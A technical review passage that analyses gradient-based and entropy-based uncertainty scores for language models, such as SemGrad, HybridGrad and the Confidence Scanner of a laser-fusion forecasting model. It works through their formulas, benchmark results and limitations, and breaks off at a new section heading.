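For a model with a billion parameters, Σ has 10¹⁸ entries, so the second approximation replaces it with a multiple of the identity matrix. This assumes all parameters have the same variance and vary independently. The formula then reduces to a constant times the squared length of g. The aleatoric part reduces to p(1 − p), evaluated at the trained parameters, and requires no gradient.

The earlier prediction head, whose output had a gradient of (3, 4) with respect to its weights, illustrates the second assumption. If both weights have a variance of 0.01, the output has a variance of 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. If the data had determined the second weight more precisely, with a variance of 0.0001, the output's variance would be about 0.09, but the squared gradient norm would still be 25. Two facts with equally long gradients therefore get the same score, even if one appeared constantly in the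 training data and the other never did. Familiarity can affect the score only by changing the gradient's length, which it may do, since training tends to shrink the gradients on well-learned examples.

Grünefeld and colleagues defend the equal-variance assumption partly by arguing that estimating Σ properly requires the training data, which companies rarely release, and that substitute data can distort the result. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort posts from 20 newsgroups, then estimated the covariance of its output layer from posts on one topic at a time. Each estimate made the model look too certain about the topic it came from. They also compared how each method ranked the posts' uncertainties with the ranking from an estimate based on all the topics. The rank correlation was 0.979 for the equal-variance assumption, 0.920 to 0.962 for the single-topic estimates,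 and 0.984 for an estimate from a representative sample.

They also argue that data constrain only a small part of a large network's parameter space. In the remaining directions, the range of plausible values depends mostly on weight decay, a training penalty that treats all parameters alike.

The approximation can be tested directly on small networks by sampling many parameter settings that fit the data and measuring how much the predictions vary. Across six classification problems, the rank correlation between this variance and the squared gradient norm ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and it exceeded 0.9 on four of them. When the output was a number, the correlation was 0.99 for a straight-line relationship but 0.81 for a curved one, where a method that estimated the covariance reached 0.97. On the curved problem, the data constrained some directions in parameter space thousands of times more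 tightly than others, so squared norms may be unreliable for numerical forecasts.

The correlation also depended on model size. On one problem, it was 0.97 for a model with 12 parameters, fell to 0.66 at about 17,000, and rose to 0.87 at about a million. With a reference method that needs less compute, the correlation stayed at 0.96 or above up to 67 million parameters. However, that method itself assumes that parameters vary independently, so comparing against it can't reveal the error this assumption causes. The argument for extending the approximation to language models, which have billions of parameters, relies on the trend in these smaller models.

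### Does the squared norm predict wrong answers?

A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty isn't necessarily a good confidence score. Grünefeld and colleagues tested their estimates on four open language models and two datasets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. For a multi-token answer, they averaged the token probabilities and took the gradient of the average. The table gives the mean AUROC for predicting whether an answer is correct.

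| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| p(1 − p) and squared gradient norm | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The combination scores best on TruthfulQA but clearly worse than P(True) on TriviaQA, where the gradient alone performs close to chance. Grünefeld and colleagues explain the difference by the type of question. A model that has memorized a false fact may assign it high probability under all plausible parameters, so errors in factual recall needn't coincide with epistemic uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, the popular answer competes with the true one, and a small change in the parameters could change which one the model gives. P(True) does poorly there because a model that has learned a misconception will also judge it true when asked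 to check.

The explanation is plausible, but most of the winning score comes from p(1 − p), which a user can compute from token probabilities. Adding the gradient raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA by 0.027 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.054) and made no significant difference on TriviaQA. The effect also varied by model, with the AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.69 for Phi-4 but slipping from 0.69 to 0.68 for Llama 3.2 3B. The combined score used two inputs, while the scores it was compared with used one each, so a fairer test would also have combined P(True) with p(1 − p).

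Another possible weakness is the use of p instead of ln p. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of ln p, so it is short for improbable answers as well as for probable ones. With respect to the logits, its length is 0.11 for the distribution (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.31 for (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but only about 0.09 for a token with a probability of 0.1 when the rest is spread over many others. Similarly, p(1 − p) is 0.09 at both 0.9 and 0.1. This is correct for a variance, because an event with a 10% chance is as predictable as one with a 90% chance. But it is odd as a measure of confidence in the answer, since a token only slightly more likely than many alternatives scores about the same as one with a probability of 0.9.

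The scores also failed to carry over from one model to another. The team trained a classifier to predict correctness from three models' squared gradient norms, then applied it to the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. For Phi-4 it was 0.37 and 0.40, so the relationship learned from the other models was reversed. Dividing by the squared length of the parameter vector to correct for differences in scale didn't help. A threshold that works for one model therefore can't be relied on for another, and each model needs its own set of answers graded for correctness.

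### Why valid alternatives mislead parameter gradients

Open-ended questions cause a different problem, because the gradient for a single answer can be nonzero even when the model has learned the true distribution. In the example of the princess in *Frozen*, that distribution was 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. If a model has learned exactly these probabilities, the logit gradient is (0.33, −0.33) when it answers Elsa, with a length of 0.47, and (−0.67, 0.67) when it answers Anna, with a length of 0.95. The two gradients cancel when weighted by how often each answer occurs, but a user sees only one answer and its nonzero gradient. Perfect training makes the gradient for an answer vanish only when that answer is the single right one.

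*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* (ICML 2026) makes this argument and proposes differentiating with respect to the question's meaning instead. Its method, SemGrad, assumes that a model should give nearly the same distribution of answers to paraphrases of a question. If a slight change in how the model represents the question sharply changes the probability of its answer, the model has probably not learned the subject well.

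Taking the gradient with respect to a hidden state can help, as the chain rule shows. In the *Frozen* example, this gradient of ln p(Elsa) is 0.33 times the difference between the gradients of the two logits. If small changes to the question's representation move both logits equally, the difference is zero, and the model counts as certain even though it splits its probability between two names. Gradients for the output layer's weights can't cancel like this, because each token has its own row of weights.

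SemGrad still has the other problem. The factor of 0.33 is 1 − p(Elsa), which approaches zero as the probability approaches 1. A model that gives the same false answer to every paraphrase, with a probability near 1, therefore gets an uncertainty score near zero. The paper's claim that SemGrad is independent of how sharply the model's distribution peaks is too strong.

### Choosing hidden states and weighting tokens

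SemGrad requires hidden states that represent a question's meaning and not just its words. To find them, the researchers had another language model write five paraphrases of each question, then ran all the versions through the model under test. For each layer and token position, they computed a semantic preservation score, which is the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) between hidden states for paraphrases of the same question, minus the average similarity between those for different questions. If paraphrases had a similarity of 0.9 and different questions 0.4, the score would be 0.5. A hidden state that was nearly the same for every question would score near zero.

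For each model, one token position had the highest average preservation score on all three datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, it was a formatting marker that opens a turn in the chat. In Mistral Nemo 12B, it was the last token of the user's question. The lower layers scored near zero. SemGrad uses the upper half of the layers at the chosen position, except the last layer, which later tokens don't draw on. Among other hidden states tested, those with higher preservation scores gave gradients that predicted correctness better. This supports the idea that sensitivity to meaning matters, rather than sensitivity to any disturbance.

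The output tokens need weights too, because some of them carry little meaning. SemGrad multiplies each token's log-probability by its entropy H_t, adds up the results, and takes the gradient with respect to the chosen hidden states h:

SemGrad = average size of the components of ∂/∂h Σ H_t ln p(y_t)

The calculation treats the entropies as fixed, ignoring how they would change with h. (The fusion score instead uses gradients to weight entropies.) The stated reason for the weights is that uninformative tokens always have low entropy. That holds for "berra" in the earlier answer "It is Canberra", which gets a weight of zero. But "It" gets 1.03 and "Can" only 0.52, although "Can" is the token that names the city. The gradient may correct for this if the choice of opening word hardly depends on the question's meaning. Either way, the weights improved SemGrad in the team's tests. They are also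 a second reason a confidently wrong answer scores near zero, since its tokens have low entropy.

The team applied the same weights to gradients of the output layer's parameters and named the result ParaGrad. HybridGrad combines the two scores according to the average token entropy H:

HybridGrad = (1 − e^(−H)) × SemGrad + e^(−H) × ParaGrad

The Canberra answer has an average entropy of 0.39 nats, which gives ParaGrad a weight of 0.68. The formula treats high entropy as a sign that a question has several valid answers. But high entropy can also mean that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and Tomov and colleagues proved that the model's distribution over answers isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

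### How well SemGrad and HybridGrad work

The tests ran the three models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ (science exam questions). The table shows the AUROC averaged over the models. SAR, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, samples five answers and weights tokens by a second model's estimate of their relevance.

| Score | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.750 | 0.838 | 0.605 |
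| Semantic entropy | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.631 |
| SAR | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.670 |
| Output-layer gradient, unweighted | 0.743 | 0.834 | 0.641 |
| ParaGrad | 0.750 | 0.848 | 0.670 |
| SemGrad | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.703 |
| HybridGrad | 0.753 | 0.839 | 0.705 |

On TruthfulQA, where many questions accept several answers, SemGrad beats ParaGrad for all three models, as the theory predicts. The dataset has only 817 questions, so each model's AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.02. The consistent result across models is therefore better evidence than the gap for any one model. On the two datasets where each question has a single right answer, SemGrad is slightly worse than ParaGrad. HybridGrad has the best overall average, 0.766, compared with 0.753 for SAR.

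For questions with one short answer, parameter gradients add little information beyond the token probabilities. On SciQ and TriviaQA, the plain log-probability of the answer (first row of the table) does as well as the unweighted gradient and almost as well as the best method. This fits the derivation above, in which an output-layer gradient is the logit gradient times the length of a hidden state.

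These results seem to conflict with those of Grünefeld and colleagues, whose gradient score got 0.52 on TriviaQA. One likely reason is that the SemGrad team differentiated ln p, whose gradient keeps growing as an answer becomes less probable, while Grünefeld and colleagues differentiated p. They also took gradients for all the parameters instead of the output layer, and used different models, most of them compressed to 4 bits per weight. Something else must differ as well, because semantic entropy, which uses no gradients, scored 0.55 on TriviaQA in one study and 0.80 in the other. It is therefore safer to compare scores within each study than between the two.

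The researchers tested SemGrad on short answers. They expect it to do worse on long ones, where many correct or uninformative tokens could dilute the signal. They suggest first splitting long responses into separate claims.

### Finding the wrong step in a long answer

Input sensitivity can also help locate an error. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds small random noise to the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and measures how much the log-probability of each generated token varies. For small noise, this variance is approximately the noise variance times the squared length of the log-probability's gradient with respect to the embeddings. Grünefeld and colleagues use the same approximation for noise in the parameters.

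In one example, sensitivity to a perturbation identified a model's mistake, while probability alone would have singled out a harmless word. The model was tracking football players who swap positions and wrongly concluded that Claire was now left midfielder. The perturbation lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of the correct "right" from 0.222 to 0.295. Elsewhere in the response, the model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked as well. The perturbation barely changed that probability, lowering it to 0.248.

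A second version replaces random noise with a step along the gradient, in the direction that makes the whole response less probable. Wen and colleagues tested both versions on responses with reasoning errors, using three models on math and logic problems. At the stricter of two cutoffs, 10%, the gradient version located the first wrong step in 34% to 45% of responses, depending on the model and type of problem, compared with 13% to 25% for the highest token entropy in each step and 25% to 29% for a method that perturbs the model's weights. The gradient version only ranks places within one response, so it doesn't show whether the response contains an error at all.

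### Using the direction of the gradient

A gradient has a direction as well as a length, and a trained classifier can use the direction. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) computes parameter gradients for two fixed replies, such as "Sure" and "Unfortunately", instead of for the model's own answer. It averages these gradients over questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. A small classifier then takes as input how closely the gradient for a new question aligns with these averages in each layer. Across eleven models and four datasets, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86. *AURORA* (2026) also uses direction, by comparing the update that an example would cause with the model's existing weight matrices.

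Using fixed replies avoids the vanishing gradient, because a model can assign high probability to a false answer without assigning high probability to a reply that begins with "Sure". But the score then depends only on the question, so Grad Detect can identify questions that a model is likely to get wrong but can't choose among candidate answers. It also needs labeled examples for every model, whereas SemGrad needs only paraphrases.

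### The cost of a gradient

Gradient methods need the model's weights, a backward pass, and enough memory to store the intermediate results of the forward pass, as in a training step, but they don't need to generate extra answers. Grünefeld and colleagues measured 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per question for the gradient norm on one H100 processor, after the model had written its answer. P(True) and the two entropy methods, which sampled five to ten more answers, took 3 to 11 seconds, so the gradient norm was 46 to 107 times as fast.

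SemGrad's speed advantage was much smaller. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, writing an answer took 0.21 seconds. SemGrad added 0.26 seconds, HybridGrad 0.29, SAR 0.47 and semantic entropy 0.51. The advantage was smaller partly because a limitation of the software library meant computing gradients for every token of the question when only one token's were needed. The sampling baseline was also far faster. Ten samples took only about two and a half times as long as one answer, which suggests that the program generated them in parallel. The speedup from gradients depends heavily on how efficiently the competing method samples.

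An answer's log-probability takes less computation than sampling because it is a by-product of generating the answer. SemGrad, by contrast, more than doubled the time per question. Its average AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.703, compared with 0.605 for log-probability, but it did slightly worse than log-probability on SciQ and TriviaQA.

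## How are entropy and saliency combined into one score?

SemGrad uses token entropies to weight the terms of a gradient. *Inertial Confinement Fusion Forecasting via Large Language Models* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses gradients to weight entropies. Its score, the Confidence Scanner, gives a separate confidence for each of the 400 numbers in a forecast. The formula is simple enough to work through by hand, and many of the score's limits follow from the algebra alone.

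### A language model that forecasts X-rays

In laser fusion, also called inertial confinement fusion, laser beams heat the surface of a small target filled with fuel. The surface blows off, and the recoil drives the rest of the target inward until the fuel is hot and dense enough for its nuclei to fuse. Instabilities in the plasma around the target divert some of the laser's energy into fast electrons, which can heat the fuel too early and weaken the implosion. Physicists study these electrons by detecting the hard X-rays they emit.

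Chen and colleagues built LPI-LLM (LPI stands for laser-plasma instabilities), a model that uses the intensity of the laser pulse to forecast the X-ray signal. Their data come from 100 shots at OMEGA, a laser facility at the University of Rochester. Each shot has 400 time steps of 0.025 nanoseconds, or 10 nanoseconds in all. They used 80 shots for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. A successful shot at the larger National Ignition Facility costs about a million dollars, so before firing, physicists would like to know which parts of a forecast to doubt.

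Most of LPI-LLM is an existing language model, such as Llama 3 8B, with frozen weights. The idea comes from reservoir computing, which keeps a large network fixed and trains only a small output layer. The language model receives a text prompt that describes the experiment, the task and some statistics of the laser signal, such as its median. It also receives vectors that two encoder networks compute from the signal. A small prediction head then converts the model's final-layer hidden states, rather than generated text, into the X-ray forecast.

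The head starts with a convolution, which applies one set of weights to successive blocks of 32 numbers. A normalization step follows, then GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Finally, a linear layer turns 128 numbers into the forecast. Chen and colleagues report that the head has 51,200 parameters, which is 128 × 400, so the linear layer apparently produces all 400 time steps at once.

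### Why not use token entropy directly?

When a language model answers a question in words, the probabilities used to compute entropy also determine which words the user sees. In LPI-LLM, one matrix turns a hidden state into word probabilities, but the head turns the same hidden state into part of an X-ray forecast. Chen and colleagues argue that the head's nonlinear transformation distorts the relation between tokens and confidence, so the entropy of the tokens doesn't consistently reflect confidence at each time step. The score also uses about 50 tokens for a forecast of 400 time steps, and no token belongs to a particular step. Saliency links the tokens to the forecast by measuring how strongly each time step depends on each token.

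The team cites two papers from 2023 as examples of methods that use token entropy directly, but only one fits. Huang, Song and colleagues (2023) use output probabilities in *Look Before You Leap*, and they found that the scores they tested were better at filtering out blatant mistakes than at catching subtle ones from strong commercial models. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) sample several answers and measure how similar the texts are, without using token probabilities. Neither paper deals with a separate numerical head, so the problem Chen and colleagues describe is still new.

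This diagnosis is incomplete, because a linear head can have the same problem. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b. The vocabulary has two words, with logits a and 0, and the head's forecast is b. The entropy is 0.69 nats at a = 0, where the two words are equally likely, and 0.04 nats at a = 5. The forecast is b in both cases, so the entropy carries no information about it.

Weighting by saliency can't fix this. The derivative of the forecast with respect to b is 1, so the token does influence the forecast, and a saliency-weighted score will count its entropy. But that entropy depends only on a, however much weight it gets. The Confidence Scanner therefore assumes that the language model's uncertainty about the next word tends to rise along with the head's error. This is far from obvious, since training on fusion data changed none of the language model's weights, and the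 forecast doesn't use the word probabilities. Chen and colleagues support the assumption only empirically, with plots of the score beside the forecast error.

### The calculation, step by step

The program runs the prompt and the laser signal through the language model once. It keeps the final-layer hidden states of the last k tokens, where k is 50 by default. The paper calls this set of hidden states E_k.

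For each hidden state, the program computes the probability distribution over the next token and the entropy of that distribution. This gives a list H, with one entropy H_t for each token t. These are ordinary token entropies, except that the program never samples a token from the distributions.

The head then converts the same hidden states into the forecast P, with one value P_i for each time step i. The program differentiates each P_i with respect to the hidden states. If g_it is the resulting saliency of token t for time step i, a softmax over the tokens turns the saliencies into weights:

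s_it = e^(g_it) / Σ e^(g_iu)

where the sum runs over all the tokens u. For each time step, the weights are positive and add up to 1. Together they form the matrix S. Chen and colleagues write the score as C = −H × S, which for a single time step means

C_i = −Σ s_it H_t

The score is the negative of the saliency-weighted entropy, so higher values mean more confidence. The method has no trained parameters of its own.

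The gradient goes back only as far as the last hidden layer, not to the laser signal or the prompt. Each hidden state in that layer mixes information from many earlier tokens, so a high saliency shows that the head relies on a particular vector, but not which part of the laser pulse is behind it. Finding out whether the forecast depends on the start or the end of the pulse would require a gradient with respect to the signal itself, which means a backward pass through the whole language model.

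Stopping early reduces the memory and computation needed for the score. The gradient methods in the previous section need enough memory to store the language model's intermediate results, whereas this one differentiates only a small head. Each of the 400 outputs needs a separate gradient, but each gradient is quick to calculate.

### A worked example

Suppose the forecast depends on only three tokens, with entropies of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.5 nats. Their plain average is 1.23 nats. The table gives the score for four sets of saliencies.

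| Saliencies | Weights | C |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | −0.53 |
| (0.02, 0, 0) | 0.338, 0.331, 0.331 | −1.23 |
| (−2, 0, 0) | 0.063, 0.468, 0.468 | −1.65 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −1.23 |

With saliencies of (2, 0, 0), only the first token influences the forecast. It has low entropy and gets most of the weight, so the confidence is fairly high. However, the softmax never gives a token zero weight, so the other two tokens still contribute 0.37 of the 0.53 nats.

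With saliencies of (0.02, 0, 0), the first token is again the only one with any influence. But the softmax depends on the differences between saliencies, not their ratios, so a difference of 0.02 leaves the three weights nearly equal. The score is then almost exactly the negative of the average entropy, and the gradient has almost no effect on it.

With a saliency of −2, a small increase in the hidden state lowers the forecast as much as it would raise it with a saliency of 2. But the softmax gives the first token the smallest weight of the three, because −2 is less than zero. The score falls to −1.65, mostly because of two tokens that the forecast doesn't depend on.

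When there are more tokens, a token needs a larger saliency lead to get a large share of the weight. If one token out of 51 has a saliency of 2 and the rest have zero, its weight is only 0.13, compared with 0.787 in the example. To get half the total weight, it would need a saliency of ln 50, or about 3.9. At that saliency, on a straight-line approximation, a change of 0.13 in the hidden state could move the forecast by 0.5 volts, which is large given that most of the shots peak between 0.25 and 0.5 volts. If the head's real saliencies are much smaller than 3.9, the Confidence Scanner stays close to mean token entropy.

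### What a weighted average can't do

C is a weighted average of the token entropies with the sign reversed, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of the negated entropies. In the example, that means between −2.5 and −0.2, whatever the saliencies are. If every token has high entropy, the forecast gets a low confidence score regardless of which tokens influence it most. The score is the same at all 400 time steps if the tokens all have equal entropy.

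C is not a probability either, since it is never positive. Its lowest possible value depends on the vocabulary size. It is −11.8 for Llama 3, which has about 128,000 tokens, and −10.4 for Llama 2, which has 32,000. A physicist can't tell from a score of −0.53 how often such a forecast is right or how many volts off it might be. To find out, they would have to compare scores with errors on past shots.

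The score also doesn't reflect the overall size of the gradient. Adding the same amount to every saliency leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so (5, 5, 5) gives the same result as no influence at all. A forecast that would shift sharply if any hidden state changed slightly can therefore get the same score as one that would barely move. Grünefeld and colleagues and the SemGrad team both treat a large gradient as a sign of uncertainty. In the Confidence Scanner, however, increasing one token's saliency raises the confidence C whenever that token's entropy is below the current weighted average. In the example, increasing the first saliency from 0 to 2 makes the forecast more sensitive but raises its score from −1.23 to −0.53.

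### Units, signs and constants

The forecasts are in volts, the unit of the detector signal. If the head gave the same forecast in millivolts, every output and derivative would be 1,000 times as large. Saliencies of (0.02, 0, 0) would become (20, 0, 0), and the score would rise from −1.23 to −0.20 solely because of the change in unit. The score approaches the plain average of the entropies as the unit gets larger, and the entropy of the token with the highest saliency as the unit gets smaller.

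A change of units can even reverse the ranking of two time steps. For example, with the same three entropies, one time step might have saliencies of (0, 1, 0) in volts and another (1, 0, 0.9). Their scores are −1.15 and −1.25, so the forecast looks more reliable at the first time step. In millivolts, the scores become −1.00 and −0.20, and the second looks far more reliable. Rescaling a finished score doesn't change the AUROC or rank correlations, but changing the units can, because it rescales the saliencies inside the softmax.

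The scale of the hidden states matters for the same reason. If a language model's hidden states were twice as large and the head's weights half as large, the forecast would be identical but the saliencies would be half as large. So scores from LPI-LLM with Llama 3 aren't directly comparable to scores from LPI-LLM with Gemma 2, even for the same shot.

Reversing the sign of the output also changes the score. A head could forecast how far the signal falls below a fixed voltage, which gives the same information as the signal. Every saliency would then change sign, and a score of −0.53 would become −1.65. Taking the absolute values of the saliencies would remove this dependence on sign, and dividing each by their sum, instead of applying the softmax, would also remove the dependence on units. The saliencies (2, 0, 0), (0.02, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) would then all give a score of −0.20, the value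 for the only token with any influence.

The formula uses the slope of the head's output but not its value, so adding a constant error doesn't change the score. Suppose someone adds 0.2 volts to every output of a perfect forecast. All 400 time steps are now wrong by 0.2 volts, which is large compared with peaks of 0.25 to 0.5 volts. But the derivative of a constant is zero, so the saliencies don't change. The entropies don't change either, so every value of C stays the same.

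Lin and colleagues use a normal distribution to illustrate the earlier distinction between uncertainty and confidence in a particular prediction. The variance measures uncertainty, and a prediction's distance from the mean, in standard deviations and with a minus sign, can measure confidence. If the mean is 0.30 volts and the standard deviation is 0.05, a forecast of 0.30 has a confidence of 0 and a forecast of 0.40 has a confidence of −2. The Confidence Scanner can't make this comparison because it gives the same score to two heads with the same slopes but different forecasts, so it behaves more like a measure of uncertainty, despite its name.

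### Differences between time steps and between shots

The language model runs once per forecast, so all 400 time steps share the same list of entropies. Any change in the score during a shot therefore comes from saliency. Entropy sets the level around which the score varies and the limits of that variation.

The X-ray signal in a shot is fairly uniform at the beginning and end and peaks in between. If the head has learned to output nearly the same value at an early or late time step whatever the hidden states are, its saliencies there are close to zero, and the score is close to the negative of the plain average of the entropies. Near the peak, where the forecast depends more on the hidden states, the score can rise above that level if the tokens with high saliency have low entropy, or fall below it if they have high entropy. A change in the score around the peak may thus reflect only that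 the head is more sensitive there.

Saliencies may also differ little from one shot to the next. For a linear head they would not differ at all. The earlier head, y = 2a + 0.1b, has derivatives of 2 and 0.1 whatever a and b are, so the softmax would give the first token 87% of the weight in every forecast. The head of LPI-LLM has one nonlinear step, the GELU function φ. Once training is over, the convolution and the normalization only multiply and add fixed numbers. If z_j is one of the 128 numbers that enter the GELU function and W_ij is its weight for time step i, then apart from a constant

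P_i = Σ W_ij φ(z_j)

and the derivative with respect to a hidden state e_t is

∂P_i/∂e_t = Σ W_ij φ′(z_j) ∂z_j/∂e_t

The weights W_ij and the derivatives ∂z_j/∂e_t are the same for every shot. Only the 128 slopes φ′(z_j) can change, from close to 0 when z_j is well below zero to close to 1 when it is well above. Two shots with similar slopes have similar saliencies at each time step, even if the forecast is accurate for one and badly wrong for the other. If their entropies are also similar, the score will follow nearly the same curve in both. A fixed curve could still match the errors if they usually occur at the same point in each shot, so one would have to compare the score with the average curve over many shots to find out whether it responds to the individual shot.

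### Details that the paper leaves open

A hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the derivative of one output with respect to one token is a vector of the same size. The formula uses a single saliency number for each token, but Chen and colleagues don't say how they reduce the vector to one number. They might add up the components, take the vector's length or use something else.

Whether saliency is the sum of the gradient's components or its length can change which token gets the most weight. Suppose two tokens have entropies of 0.2 and 2.5, and the gradient is (3, −4) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. Adding the components gives saliencies of −1 and 1, so most of the weight goes to the second token and C is −2.23. Taking the lengths gives 5 and 1, so nearly all the weight goes to the first token and C is −0.24. Lengths are never negative, so they would also solve the problem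 with signs. The program may instead apply the softmax to all the components of all the tokens together, then add up the weights for each token.

The structure of the head is unclear too. Dividing 4,096 by the convolution's block size of 32 gives 128, the number of inputs to the linear layer, which suggests the convolution runs along the components of a hidden state. But that doesn't explain how the hidden states of 50 tokens become one set of 128 numbers. If the convolution runs along the tokens instead, a block of 32 fits into 50 tokens only once. Without padding, the remaining 18 tokens would have no influence on the forecast, but the softmax would still give each of them a positive weight.

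One minor gap is that the paper's formula for the hidden states runs from token n − k to token n, which makes 51 tokens when k = 50. A larger one is that the paper describes the Confidence Scanner as both estimating confidence for each shot and giving a score for each time step, but the formula only gives a score for each time step. There is no rule for combining 400 scores into one. A physicist choosing between two designs would want a single number for each, but an average over all the time steps might hide a doubtful peak among hundreds of quiet steps.

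An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Inertial Confinement Fusion Forecasting via LLMs*, has the same formula and the same gaps. It uses the word "re-calibrates" for what the method does to confidence across tokens. The later version uses "redistributes", which is more accurate because calibration would require comparing forecasts with the measured X-ray signal, and the formula doesn't do that. The formula alone isn't enough to reproduce the score. The code would settle most of these questions, and the team promised to release it once a conference or journal accepted the paper.

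### An alternative: forecasts written as tokens

A model can also avoid the mismatch between words and forecasts by writing its forecast as tokens. *Decomposition-Guided Diffusion Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion Prediction* (Zhang, Gopalaswamy and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related task, forecasting how many neutrons a fusion shot emits over time. Its model has a vocabulary of 10,000 numeric tokens, each standing for a value between −0.5 and 0.5 on a normalized scale. The token probabilities are therefore probabilities of forecast values, and their entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the forecast without needing a gradient to connect them.

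Entropy is still an imperfect measure for numbers, because it ignores the distance between values. A model's entropy is 0.69 nats whether it splits its probability equally between 0.3000 and 0.3001 or between −0.3 and 0.3, even though the first two values are nearly identical and the second two are more than half the scale apart. The standard deviation would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.00005 in the first and 0.3 in the second.

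Zhang and colleagues use token probabilities only while the model is producing a forecast, and they report no confidence score for the finished one. Their model starts with blanks and fills them in over 128 steps, and at each step it can erase doubtful tokens and predict them again. Erasing the tokens with the lowest probability gave a mean squared error of 0.064 on 50 test shots. Erasing tokens at random gave 0.096, and erasing those with the highest entropy gave 0.134. Erasing by entropy was also worse than erasing at random for predicting the timing of the peak and the total number of neutrons. One possible reason is that a token whose probability is spread over many neighboring values has high entropy even when all those values are nearly right.

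## Does the combined score track error in the fusion forecasts it was built for?

Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of LPI-LLM's forecasts, but they support its confidence score, the Confidence Scanner, only with plots. The forecasts were more accurate than those of every other method in the comparison, but this is weak evidence for the score because a model can be accurate on average and still give no useful sign of which forecasts are bad.

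### How accurate the forecasts are

The main measure is cumulative absolute error, which adds up the absolute errors over the 400 time steps of a shot after setting very small values to zero. The table gives results for the ten test shots.

| Method | Cumulative error |
|---|---|
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 5.82 |
| HoGRC (the best reservoir computing method) | 4.20 |
| Time-LLM (uses a language model) | 3.48 |
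| GPT4TS (uses a language model) | 3.34 |
| Physics simulation | 2.88 |
| LPI-LLM with Llama 2 7B | 2.15 |
| LPI-LLM with Llama 3 8B | 1.90 |

A total error of 1.90 volts over 400 steps averages about 0.005 volts per step, but a few steps have much larger errors. The paper gives averages of 0.14 volts for what it calls the worst 1% of errors and 0.11 volts for the worst 5%. These percentages don't fit the total, since 5% of the steps is 20, and 20 errors averaging 0.11 volts add up to 2.2 volts. The figures may instead cover the single worst step and the worst five.

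The physics simulation tracks particles in the plasma and takes about ten hours on 19,584 processor cores, while LPI-LLM takes about four seconds. Cao (2022) reported that predictions from this kind of simulation agreed with the measured X-rays within the experimental error bars, after allowing for inaccuracies in the simulations. Random measurement noise also counts as forecast error, and no score computed from the laser pulse can predict it.

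Ten shots are also a small sample. LPI-LLM's error was 1.19 on the ten validation shots, which the team used to choose settings such as the size of the prediction head. Its error was 1.90 on the test shots, one of which had unusually weak X-rays. Some of the competing methods were weak. The LSTM predicted nearly flat lines close to zero, and the comparison doesn't include a forecast that repeats the average training shot. Still, LPI-LLM's lead over the other trained methods is large, and it is probably the better forecaster on shots like these.

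### What the confidence plots show

Chen and colleagues plot confidence beside forecast error for two example shots in the main text and four test shots in an appendix. They see a clear correlation in the plots, with confidence lower where error is higher. They add that confidence is especially high at the peaks of the X-ray signal.

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a correlation coefficient, an AUROC or any measure of calibration, although the plotted scores and errors are enough to compute a correlation. Neither compares the score with unweighted entropy, so the plots can't show whether saliency improves it. The main text of the earlier version makes the same claim from the same kind of plot. In *AI-assisted prediction of laser-plasma instabilities for inertial confinement fusion*, an abstract for an October 2024 conference, team member Ren promised to address the trustworthiness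 of the models but gave no figures.

A plot with 400 points per shot looks like more evidence than it is. The time steps are only 0.025 nanoseconds apart, so neighboring errors resemble each other, and so do neighboring scores. Suppose each series has a correlation of 0.95 with itself one step later, and this correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps. The number of independent points that would carry the same information is then about

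400 × (1 − 0.95²) / (1 + 0.95²) ≈ 20

Two unrelated series of 20 independent points often have a correlation of 0.2 in either direction, and occasionally 0.4. Even if the score were unrelated to error, the correlation would have the right sign in all four plotted shots one time in sixteen.

The score may also just follow the phase of the pulse, and testing more shots wouldn't fix that. Suppose that in every shot the score is −1.4 during the 100 steps when the signal is rising or falling and −1.2 during the other 300. If the errors are 0.01 volts in the first group and 0.001 in the second, the correlation between score and error is −1. If the errors in another shot were ten times larger, the scores and the correlation would be the same. All ten test shots could therefore show a perfect correlation while the score gave a physicist no information about any particular shot.

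The claim about peaks makes this explanation more plausible. A forecast with the right shape but slightly wrong timing has its largest errors where the signal is steep. If the signal rises by 0.02 volts per step and the forecast is three steps late, the error is 0.06 volts on the slope and close to zero at the top, where the signal is briefly flat. A confidence score that is always higher at the peak than on the slopes would then track the error even if it carried no information about the individual forecast. The Confidence Scanner could easily behave this way, since its saliencies may differ little between shots.

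### Do the word entropies mean anything?

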